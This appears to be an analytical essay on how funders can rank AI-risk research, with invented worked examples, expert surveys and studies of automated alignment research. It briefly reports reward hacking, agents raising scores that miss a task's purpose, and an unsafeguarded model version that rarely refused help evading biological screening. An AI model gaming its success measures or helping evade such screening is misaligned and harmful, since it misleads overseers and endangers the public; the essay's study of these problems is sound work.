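If 60% of people pick dangerous capabilities over false information, the strength of dangerous capabilities is 1.5 times that of false information. Twenty-four categories make 276 pairs, so if 272 experts each judged 30 random pairs, every pair would receive about 30 answers. A catalogue of 1,725 entries would make almost 1.5 million pairs, far too many to cover this way.

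This design would remove the problem of the five boxes, because each question offers two options. It would also let everyone judge every category. But the strengths measure how often people prefer one answer, not how much worse one risk is. If everybody thought one risk was slightly worse than another, 100% would choose the worse one. The categories would also still overlap.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested how well separate groups agree when they compare AI risks in pairs. Researchers could test this by replacing the broad categories with about a dozen specific scenarios. They could then randomly assign several groups to pairwise comparison, deliberative ranking or the 100-point format, and check which format produced the most similar rankings across groups. If they included a few scenarios whose frequency and cost are already known, they could also check which rankings were most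 accurate.

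## From severity to the value of further research

A funder choosing research has to weigh the size of each harm, how much of it more work would prevent, and how much work people already do on it. 80,000 Hours combines these into one quantity, the good done by each extra unit of money or labour.

### Three ratios and their product

The quantity is the product of three ratios:

- **Importance:** good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
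- **Tractability:** percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in effort ÷ extra £1

Each of the two percentages appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so multiplying the ratios cancels both and leaves good done ÷ extra £1.

Suppose fraud with cloned voices costs £1 billion a year and people spend £20 million a year on preventing it. Solving 1% of the problem is worth £10 million. If doubling the effort would solve 5% of it, a 1% increase would solve about 0.05%, worth £500,000. A 1% increase costs £200,000, so each extra £1 prevents £2.50 of fraud. A shorter way to get the same answer is:

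*good done per extra £1 = yearly harm × share that doubling the effort would remove ÷ current yearly spending*

Dividing by current spending is the most disputed step. It makes sense if each doubling of spending solves about the same amount of the problem, because the first £1 million then achieves far more than the hundredth. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish roughly this way. *Against neglectedness* objects that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

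The objection is strongest when returns don't diminish. Suppose every £10,000 pays for an audit that fixes one hiring tool. The next £10,000 then fixes one tool whether people already spend £1 million or £10 million. Doubling the larger budget fixes ten times as many extra tools as doubling the smaller one, so tractability is ten times higher at the larger budget, which exactly offsets its lower neglectedness. A funder who used the same tractability figure for both would wrongly rate extra money as ten times more valuable at the smaller budget. The forum wiki entry edited by Pablo (2022) describes a simpler version for such cases, which merges tractability and neglectedness into "leverage", the percentage of a problem solved per extra person or dollar.

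Tractability is typically the hardest of the three to estimate because it requires a prediction about work nobody has done. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling effort might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow.

The main catalogue of solutions does not contain better figures. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 actions for reducing AI risks from 13 documents. They did not evaluate the actions' effectiveness, cost or effects on one another, and many of the actions don't specify a risk. The catalogue has 127 entries on testing and auditing and nine on aligning models with human values, but Saeri and colleagues point out that these counts need not reflect importance.

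### Adding up separate scores

Many people score each factor from 1 to 5 and add the scores. Suppose a terrible harm gets 5 for importance, 5 for neglectedness and 1 for tractability, because nobody has any idea how to prevent it, for a total of 11. A moderate harm with a promising remedy gets 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. If a tractability of 1 means that extra work would achieve nothing, a funder gains nothing by choosing the terrible harm, despite its higher score. Multiplying the underlying ratios would have shown this, because a tractability of zero makes the product zero.

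Short scales also hide enormous differences. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion of annual spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. On a five-point scale, the two can be at most four points apart.

Adding scores works if each step on the scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same amount, as on a risk scale with tenfold steps. 80,000 Hours uses two points for each tenfold difference on all three factors. It regards a difference of four points (a hundredfold) as reasonably reliable, and a difference of three points or fewer (up to about thirtyfold) as more of a close call.

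All three factors must also describe the same problem. A funder who counts the harm from every possible pandemic, but only the few people who study AI-assisted ones, will greatly exaggerate the case for that research. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones because somebody has already picked out the promising part, so "combating malaria" will look better than "global health". Detailed entries in a risk catalogue can therefore help a funder find a good project inside a mediocre category, but it is unfair to compare one category's best entry with the whole of another.

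### Three unlike entries

The table applies the formula to three very different catalogue entries. All the figures are invented. Each cell gives a middle estimate followed by a range.

| | Biased hiring tools | AI-assisted bioweapons | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm | £1 billion (£0.5 billion to £2 billion) | £2.5 billion (£50 million to £25 billion) | £200 million (£2 million to £2 billion) |
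| Share removed by doubling effort | 5% (2% to 10%) | 4% (1% to 10%) | 1% (0.1% to 5%) |
| Current yearly spending | £50 million (£25 million to £100 million) | £50 million (£25 million to £100 million) | £5 million (£2.5 million to £10 million) |
| **Good done per extra £1** | **£1.00** (£0.10 to £8) | **£2.00** (£0.005 to £100) | **£0.40** (£0.0002 to £40) |

The estimate of harm from bioweapons is based on an assumed pandemic that would cost £500 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year (range 0.01% to 5%). The estimate of harm to AI systems is based on an assumed 1% chance that they can suffer (range 0.01% to 10%), with their suffering, if real, counted as equivalent to £20 billion of harm a year.

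On the middle estimates, bioweapons come first and AI welfare last. But the ranges in the bottom row overlap almost completely, so the order means little. It is more useful to change one input at a time and see which changes reverse it:

- Bioweapons fall behind hiring tools if the yearly chance of the pandemic is below 0.25%, half the middle estimate.
- They also fall behind if doubling the effort would remove less than 2% of the risk.
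- AI welfare overtakes hiring tools if the chance that AI systems can suffer is above 2.5%, and overtakes bioweapons if it is above 5%.
- AI welfare also comes first if its harm, should the suffering be real, is equivalent to more than £100 billion a year.

Current spending matters much less. Even the most extreme values in its range can only make bioweapons and hiring tools rank equally. Counting the papers or frameworks on each subject, a rough measure of neglect, would therefore do little to settle this comparison.

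Research could narrow some of the important ranges. For example, experiments can test whether an AI system helps people do dangerous laboratory work, which bears on the chance of a pandemic. But whether AI suffering is equivalent to £20 billion or £200 billion is a moral judgement that experiments cannot settle. A funder should report the ranking under several such judgements instead of building one into a score without saying so.

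### What a study is worth

The formula treats research as a way of solving part of a problem. But many studies prevent no harm themselves and are useful only if someone acts on the results. Economists call the expected benefit of better decisions the *value of information*:

*value of a study = chance that it changes a decision × average gain when it does*

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require audits of hiring tools. The audits would cost employers £30 million. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the tools are badly biased, in which case audits would prevent £100 million of harm. Otherwise, they would prevent nothing. Without further research, the expected benefit is £40 million, more than the cost, so the regulator requires audits.

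A study that could reveal for certain whether the tools are badly biased would have a 60% chance of clearing them, and the regulator would then save £30 million by dropping the audits. The study is therefore worth 0.6 × £30 million, or £18 million. If the regulator were already 95% sure of the bias, the study would be worth only £1.5 million, although the expected harm would be more than twice as large. The study would be worth nothing if ministers had promised audits regardless of the evidence.

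A study can also be wrong. If it cleared badly biased tools 10% of the time, the regulator would lose the £70 million net benefit of the audits in those cases. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.1 × £70 million, or £2.8 million, which reduces the study's value to £15.2 million.

The next table applies the same reasoning to one possible study for each of the three entries, again with invented figures.

| Study and its cost | Decision it might change | Chance of changing it | Gain if it does | Value per £1 |
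|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two ways to audit hiring tools, £1 million | Which method a regulator requires | 20% (10% to 40%) | £20 million (£10 million to £40 million) | **£4** (£1 to £16) |
| Testing how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, £2 million | Whether developers add a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk | 4% (0% to 20%) | £250 million (£5 million to £2.5 billion) | **£5** (£0 to £250) |
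| Testing whether a model's reports about its own states match anything inside it, £0.5 million | Whether a developer changes its training and halves the possible harm | 1% (0.1% to 5%) | £100 million (£1 million to £1 billion) | **£2** (£0.002 to £100) |

The chance that a study will change a decision can now reverse the ranking on its own. The bioweapons study ranks below the hiring study if its chance is below 3.2%. If developers would add the safeguard anyway, the bioweapons study has no value, however severe the pandemic would be. The welfare study ranks above both if its chance is above 2.5%.

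The gains in the table are based on today's estimates. They probably understate the value of the welfare study, because evidence that a model can suffer would also make preventing its suffering look much more worthwhile.

Decisions about bioweapons do sometimes change after a quick test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October. They found that a version without a separate layer of biological filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards had already refused these requests, so the update strengthened a second line of defence. The test was still a good use of three weeks because OpenAI could act on the results before the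 release.

The best objection to valuing research this way is that fundamental work often informs decisions nobody has thought of yet. In 2010, a funder could hardly have listed the choices that research on neural networks would affect. This is a good reason not to require every project to name a decision it would inform. But applicants who promise to "inform policy" should be able to name at least one policy, one person who could change it, and one result that might persuade that person.

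### When people dispute whether a risk is plausible at all

The ranges for AI welfare depend on people agreeing on a lowest and a highest chance that AI systems can suffer, and often they can't agree. If one adviser says the chance is practically zero and another says 10%, the average of 5% is a view neither holds. A funder can act sensibly without settling the dispute.

Cheap exploratory studies are one way to start. If one in 20 studies costing £100,000 leads to a project with a net benefit of £10 million, each study is worth £500,000 on average. The funder should write down in advance what result would justify a larger grant and what result would end the work. However, a small study may be unable to produce either result, and researchers would then keep recommending further studies. A weak test that finds nothing can also create false reassurance. Exploratory money is therefore best spent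 where a small experiment can distinguish between the rival views, which may not yet be possible for AI suffering.

Another approach is to spread the budget across areas. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, compares the benefits of some kinds of grant in a single unit. Open Philanthropy moves money towards the area where the next dollar does the most good, until another dollar would do about equally well in every area. It also looks for unusually good opportunities, such as reducing exposure to lead.

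If each doubling of effort on an area removes as much harm as the last, then under this procedure each area's share of total spending should be proportional to its harm multiplied by its tractability. On the middle estimates, that gives bioweapons 66%, hiring tools 33% and AI welfare 1%. Saeri and colleagues quote advice from ISO 31000 to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Following it would give AI welfare about 5%, but that split is best only if all the risks are equally tractable.

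If the chance that AI systems can suffer is 10% instead of 1%, the best share of the budget to spend on AI welfare rises to 12%. If the chance is 0.01%, the best share is close to zero. A funder who can't choose between these views could reserve, say, 5% for speculative risks and review that share every two years.

Critics can fairly call any such figure arbitrary. A reserve also rewards people for describing vast harms with tiny probabilities, which nobody can disprove. Staff may divide it equally among whatever speculative headings the catalogue contains. Requiring applicants to describe a specific path to harm and an observation that would count against it should help. The reserve need not match the ideal shares, because those apply to everyone's combined spending. 80,000 Hours recommends thinking about which way the overall allocation should move. If other funders give AI welfare too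 little, a small foundation could reasonably spend its entire budget on it.

The remaining option is to fund work that helps against many entries at once. Suppose £1 million would give independent researchers better access to leading models, so that they could study bias, dangerous biological knowledge and signs of suffering. If this reduced each of the three harms by 0.1%, it would prevent £3.7 million of harm (£1 million + £2.5 million + £0.2 million), or £3.70 for each £1 spent. If the chance of a pandemic were only 0.01%, the project would still prevent £1.25 of harm per £1, more than extra spending on any single entry in the earlier table would. The project ranks first in both cases, so the funder doesn't have to resolve the dispute about pandemics.

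That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1%. At 0.05%, the project would do worse than the best single entry in both cases. People can easily assume that a broad project helps a little with every entry, and it is hard to check afterwards whether it helped at all. Broad work can also do harm, for instance if wider access helps someone build a weapon. The case for broad work is strongest when researchers can name a specific result they expect on at least two of the entries.

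### Asking specialists to rank research

Few people have the figures these calculations need, so some organisations ask specialists to rank research directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their *Expert Survey* divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

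Respondents chose the areas they knew and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The table shows the four highest scores and one area that respondents considered important but hard to advance.

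| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
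| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The survey has no separate factor for neglectedness, but one is hardly necessary. A fixed $10 million would change a tiny field far more than a huge one, so the question about tractability already accounts for current spending. This "leverage" version of the formula avoids double counting.

The answers are less informative than the questions. They measure how strongly people agree, so a respondent could give a 5 both to research that would prevent 200 deaths and to research that would prevent 200 million. The samples are also very small. Each area received about five assessments on average, but eight of the 15 highest-ranked areas had four or fewer raters, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. If one more person had given the top area a 3 for importance, it would have fallen to a tie for fourth.

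Respondents may also favour their own work, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as "directional" and as one piece of evidence among many.

The broader patterns are more believable than the individual ranks. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests of dangerous abilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. Every area on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30, although few risk frameworks covered them. The two-year limit counts against slower work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for security problems such as protecting a model's supply chain.

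Global health researchers have a more detailed method, which Igor Rudan and colleagues developed for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) in the 2000s. Experts propose research questions and judge each one, usually on five criteria. These are whether researchers can answer the question, whether the result would lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reduce inequality. Experts score 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure, and leave unfamiliar items blank. The organisers average the scores, and may give some criteria more weight after consulting patients, officials or others with a stake in the result.

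CHNRI accounts for more of the steps between a study and a reduction in harm than a severity ranking does. If it were applied to biased hiring tools, experts would judge separately whether a new audit would work and whether employers would use it. But averaging the criterion scores has the same flaw as adding them. A question that scores 0.1 for answerability and 0.9 on the other four criteria averages 0.74, and ranks above one that scores 0.7 on all five. Multiplying the scores would give 0.07 and 0.17, which reverses the order. A funder could fix this by requiring a minimum score on each criterion before averaging.

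### Choosing between actual proposals

Funders have to choose between proposals, and even experienced researchers often disagree about which is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research and asked safety researchers to score them. Two researchers who had read the proposals separately agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for strongly held judgements. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

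This casts doubt on surveys such as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, whose respondents never discussed their ratings. It also suggests that having reviewers talk in pairs before they give a final score would be an easy improvement.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores and tested whether AI models could predict which proposal the researchers preferred. They estimate that another researcher would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but funders face this kind of choice when they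 compare applications to the same call.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for either people or models to form a considered opinion. A better test would be to fund a random selection of the proposals that reviewers ranked low and compare the results a few years later.

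### Automated research and what it makes cheap

AI systems are much better at research when they can test whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and social bias, each with several benchmarks. Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

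The agents made progress on all ten problems. On reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success), their best method closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 60% for social bias and 26% for sycophancy. The top method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

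Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per problem while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss fairly large losses. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them.

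The low cost of automated research still changes the calculation for funders. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power to train the models. If automation let each pound achieve ten times as much against biased hiring tools, the figure in the earlier table would rise from £1 to £10, well above the figures for bioweapons and AI welfare, even though the three harms themselves would be unchanged.

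Automated work therefore does favour entries that are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Their tests for social bias measure, for example, how a model describes men and women in reference letters, but not whether an employer rejects qualified applicants. None of the ten problems concerns AI welfare.

Extending automation to problems without good tests may be dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that doing so could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact and reports that the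 scores agents try to raise often do not reflect the purpose of the safety task. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using several benchmarks for each failure, and found that improvements from training against only one did not carry over to other tests.

Funders may still do better to spend their next grant on a problem that is hard to measure. Suppose benchmarks measure half of the £1 billion of harm from hiring tools, and agents remove 60% of that half for a few thousand pounds. Of the £700 million that remains, £500 million comes from things the benchmarks don't measure, such as how managers use a tool's scores. The next grant should probably go to a study of managers, which agents can't yet do with half-hour training runs.

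Good tests also become more valuable to build, because agents can work on a problem cheaply once a test exists. But a bad test could be worse than none. If researchers measured AI welfare by how often a model reports distress, agents could quickly train the model to stop reporting distress, and nobody would know whether it had stopped suffering or had ever suffered.
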